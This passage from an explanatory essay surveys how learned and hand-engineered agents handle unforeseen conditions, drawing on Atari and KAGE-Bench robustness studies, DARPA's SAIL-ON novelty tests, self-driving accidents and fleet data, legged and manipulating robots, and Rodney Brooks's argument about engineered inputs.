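The shift cancels, so the agent receives the same input as before. The researchers trained otherwise identical transformer agents with each kind of coordinates on 13 Atari games, along with a pixel agent that used a different network. Scores on the normal games are human-normalised, so 1 is a human player's score:

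| Input | Normal games | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss on HackAtari changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions measured from the screen | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Positions measured from the player | 1.10 | About 1% | 4% |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

One subtraction, chosen by a person, doubled the score and removed most of the brittleness. Object features did worse than pixels on HackAtari without the subtraction and slightly better with it, which also explains why people disagree about whether object features are robust.

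The pixel agent's loss of only 7% is hard to reconcile with the steep losses that Blüml and colleagues found. The two experiments used different games and variations and measured the loss differently, so a single robustness figure is of little use without a list of the changes tested.

The anchor is a hand-written choice that can go wrong. In a simulated game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per game when the anchor was the player and 0.7 when it was a randomly moving bystander. Derstroff and colleagues also assume a perfect object detector. When they shuffled the list of objects, agents with a simpler network lost 85% to 93% of their performance, although the scene was the same. The network had learned to depend on an object's place in the list, which few people would think of as a feature.

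### One visual change at a time

Most tests change several things at once, so it is hard to say what caused a failure. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a simple running-and-jumping game in which they can change one aspect of the picture and leave the physics and rewards alone. They trained PPO agents on pixels under one setting and tested them under another, for 34 pairs of settings with ten training runs each. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over each group:

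| What changed | Success as trained | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the platforms | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Extra moving objects | 81% | 56% |
| The character's appearance | 76% | 60% |

These figures are generous, since the researchers took the best result that each run reached at any point in training.

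An agent that always runs right and jumps, without looking at the screen, reaches the goal 59% of the time. Under changed filters and lighting, the trained agents did far worse than that. They often still covered most of the distance but failed to finish. (The blind strategy scores terribly on reward, because every jump costs points, so the trained agents had good reason to be more selective.)

How much an agent's performance dropped depended on what had varied during its training. Agents trained on a plain black background lost 92% of their success when the background turned purple. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% on purple, lime and indigo ones. Agents trained with three photographs as backgrounds did no worse on a new photograph.

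This favors learned features, but it also depends on a decision by the designer. Someone who varies the background during training has decided that the background doesn't matter, just as an engineer does by writing a detector that ignores it, though the network still learns what does matter. The designer can also choose wrongly. When Cherepanov and colleagues used a standard technique that randomly crops and resizes the picture, the agents failed to learn, probably because they needed exact screen positions to time their jumps.

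Training data can also leave the goal undetermined. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent that learned to go to red things would earn the same reward there as one that learned to go to crosses. The researchers then placed pairs of other objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent went to. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers fitted a score for each object to some of the pairs, the higher-scoring object was the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on a second goal often kept preferences from the first.

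So an agent outside its training conditions does not necessarily behave at random. It may competently pursue something that its designer never intended.

### Changes hidden from the designers

The closest large-scale equivalent of Chollet's developer-aware test was SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), ten teams built agents, six others built the tests, and a firewall kept the agent builders from learning what would change. The evaluation domains included Monopoly, Minecraft and a version of Angry Birds. *NovPhy* (2023) gives the programme's definition of a novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the world.

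The programme sorted novelties into eight types and illustrated each with chess. Six of the examples show how unequal the demands on a program would be. The right-hand column is what an ordinary chess program would have to change:

| Novelty | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| The opponent uses a new opening | None, if the program searches from the current position |
| Rooks and bishops swap starting places | A new library of openings |
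| The board has more columns | A new board representation |
| Capturing a piece also costs the program one of its own | A new rule in the search |
| Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square | A new kind of event, and a feature that counts turns |
| A player wins by capturing one piece of each type | A new goal and a new way of judging positions |

A trial began with normal games, and the change came without warning. In the Monopoly tests that *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes, the world changes at game 10. The change may be obvious or as subtle as a loaded die. Evaluators then compared the agent with a strong baseline agent that made no attempt to adapt:

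reaction = (agent's performance after) / (baseline's performance before)

improvement = (agent's performance after) / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after).

Suppose the baseline, which doesn't adapt, wins 80% of its games before the change and 10% afterwards, while the agent wins 40% afterwards. The reaction score is 0.5, because the agent wins half as often as the baseline did before the change. The improvement score is 0.8, because the agent wins four times as often as the baseline after the change.

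Several teams gave their agents a hand-written dynamics model and a way to repair it. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe one such agent, HYDRA, in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. HYDRA compares its model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, it searches for a change to the model that makes them match again, then plans with the repaired model.

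Suppose an agent's model of Angry Birds sets gravity to 10 and predicts that a bird will land 40 metres away, but the bird lands at 32. On flat ground the distance is proportional to v²/g, where v is the launch speed and g is gravity, so either raising g to 12.5 or lowering v by about 11% would explain the result. The flight time is proportional to v/g, so it falls by 20% if gravity is higher but only about 11% if the launch speed is lower. An agent that also times the flight can tell which value to change. It can correct its model after one or two shots, whereas a network trained from scratch might need thousands.

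This kind of repair can handle any change that its list of possible edits can express. The simplest is a new value for a known quantity. *NovelCraft* (2022) gives another example, in which an agent in a version of Minecraft needs rubber to build a pogo stick and some trees stop producing it. The agent has to stop tapping those trees and use them for wood, which changes several steps of a plan about 60 actions long, but its vocabulary already includes "tree", "tap" and "rubber". Such an agent cannot account for a gusting wind unless one of its edits can add a new force. Coltrane, another SAIL-ON agent, goes further by writing small changes to its model as a program, but it also has to build them from parts that people supplied.

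Repairing the dynamics model can also handle more kinds of change than tuning a policy. Ahmed and colleagues could not make their Flappy Bird controllers work under reversed gravity by adjusting constants. A planner that found the new sign of g could in principle use it to work out new actions.

Holder and colleagues don't break down the results by type of change, so their results don't show how often each kind of repair succeeded. They did find that some agents that never adapted still did well, because their method didn't depend on the detail that had changed. Agents could also recover without detecting the change accurately, and being able to describe it did little to help them adapt. In the Angry Birds tests, people still did better than the agents. Because the tests were secret, outside reviewers had difficulty checking the results.

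Researchers now apply the same idea to language-model agents that work at a command line. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) uses a language model to rate how likely each change in conditions is to occur in practice and how faithfully the test reproduces it. These ratings matter because an agent can fail on a change that would never occur.

### Self-driving cars

Public roads produce novelties that no designer chose, so driving is a much harder test than any of these games. A traditional self-driving system is modular. It divides the work between parts that correspond closely to φ, f and π, and adds a map:

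| Part | What it provides | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed map | Lanes, signs and traffic lights, known before the car arrives | Roadworks that began after the last survey |
| Object list | The position, speed and class of everything nearby | Something that fits no class or seems to change class |
| Motion forecasts | Likely paths for each class of object | A person who does what the class isn't supposed to do |
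| Driving rules | Right of way, safe distances, when to pull over | A situation in which following the rule does harm |

Hu (2025), an engineer who used to work at the robotaxi company Waymo, recalls in the talk *Agents are Robots Too* that self-driving engineers concentrated on perception from 2017 to 2020. They put boxes around objects and assumed that driving around the boxes would be fairly easy.

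In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never recognised that she was crossing. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene if the software failed, was not watching the road.

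In the second accident, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as its rules required, dragging her about 20 feet. The rule is sensible after most collisions, but nobody had written an exception for a person under the car.

An end-to-end system trains one network from sensor data to a planned path. An unfamiliar object can then influence the path without belonging to any class. But such networks find shortcuts. When Waymo researchers trained a network called ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples of human driving in 2018, imitation alone was not enough. The network could predict a driver's next move quite well by continuing the car's recent motion, so the researchers hid that motion in some of the examples. They also added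 artificial mistakes for it to recover from. (ChauffeurNet received a drawn map with boxes for the other cars, so this is another case of a shortcut learned on top of engineered features.)

Tests can also fail to expose shortcuts. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) examined a common test that compares a planned path with the one a human driver took. Most of the recorded driving was straight ahead, and a simple network given the car's own speed and motion, but no camera images, did about as well as elaborate end-to-end planners.

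Hand-written rules can also fail in conditions their designer did not foresee. A planner built around a simple rule for following the lane and the car in front won the 2023 nuPlan contest, which uses simulated traffic based on recordings. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) altered the nuPlan scenes to include events such as accidents and roadworks. Neither the rule-based planners nor the learned ones could drive safely through all the altered scenes.

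The large operators of self-driving cars have moved toward learning, though by different amounts. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser scanners and use detailed maps. In December 2025 the company described a model that is trained as a whole, from sensor input to planned path, but still identifies objects and road layout along the way. A separate layer checks the plan before the car follows it. Tesla relies mainly on cameras. In 2024 it said that neural networks had replaced more than 300,000 lines of its hand-written driving code. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in each car to monitor safety.

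Waymo has published more useful safety data than Tesla. Over 56.7 million miles driven without a human up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the company's researchers would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Tesla's figures from that period mostly cover cars with a person ready to take over, so they can't be compared with Waymo's. Even comparable figures would not show whether modular or end-to-end driving is safer, because the two companies also differ in sensors, maps, routes and supervision.

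A company with a low crash rate can still fail to foresee some conditions. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops and occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and some cars stood still in the road. Each car followed a reasonable rule, but the system failed because Waymo had assumed, separately from the driving rules, that requests for help would be rare.

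### Robots that walk and robots that handle objects

A model-based controller for a legged robot uses equations for the robot's body to work out which forces will keep it balanced. Those equations usually assume that the ground is firm and that a foot stays where the robot puts it, so the controller may not handle unfamiliar ground better than a trained network would.

In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, entirely in simulation, where the ground was always rigid. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, using only the sensors in its joints and body, and it did better than existing model-based controllers. The network had trained on many kinds of slopes, steps and slippery surfaces. It had learned to respond to the recent history of the robot's joints, which changes when a foot sinks or catches,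 whatever the cause, so it didn't need a separate category for mud.

Model-based control still has an advantage where a robot has to place its feet exactly, as on stepping stones. *DTC: Deep Tracking Control* (2024) uses a model-based planner to choose the footholds and a trained network to carry out the steps.

Handling objects requires vision, and many developers use *vision-language-action models* for this. These take camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" and output movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. After training on data from about 100 locations, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. Varied training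 improved performance in new conditions, as it did with the backgrounds in KAGE-Bench.

High scores on standard tests are weaker evidence that an agent can handle conditions its designer didn't foresee. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed one aspect at a time in a popular set of simulated robot tasks. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instructions had little effect because the models often ignored them. They seem to have learned which movements go with which scene, which is enough when the set of tasks is fixed.

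### Brooks on the input that engineers prepare

Rodney Brooks, who had answered Sutton's Bitter Lesson in 2019, returned to the subject in September 2025 with the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hope that humanoid robots will learn to use their hands from videos of people at work, citing the success of end-to-end learning from huge datasets in speech recognition, image labelling and language models.

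Brooks argues that speech, image and language systems did not learn from truly raw data. Speech systems relied on decades of work on how to capture and compress sound while keeping what a listener needs. Image networks had convolution built in, and language models receive text already split into tokens by an engineered procedure. Touch has no comparable tradition. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kinds, but there is no established way to record what they detect, and video doesn't capture any of it.

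The historical half of Brooks's argument fits the Atari evidence well, since DQN's designers prepared its input too. But he needs a stronger claim, that learning would have failed without such preparation, and later systems make that doubtful. In 2020, wav2vec 2.0 learned its speech features directly from the sound wave. Vision transformers from the same year dropped most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks and matched the best of those networks after training on enough images. ByT5, from 2021, reads plain bytes instead of tokens. Learning seems to have been possible without the engineered inputs, but to have needed more data or computation. Those inputs were also very general, since a method for compressing sound contains no vocabulary and works for any language.

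The part of Brooks's objection about touch is harder to answer. A firm grip and a loose grip on a glass can look identical on video, so a network can't learn the difference from video alone. The best reply is that this calls for better sensors, not hand-written features. If a robot has touch sensors, a network can learn what to do with the signals, just as ANYmal's network learned to use its joints. Robots have also folded laundry using only cameras and readings from their own joints, so some handling tasks can be done without touch sensors. But small mistakes matter little when folding laundry, and the objection is strongest for jobs like finding a key in a pocket, where a camera provides no useful information.
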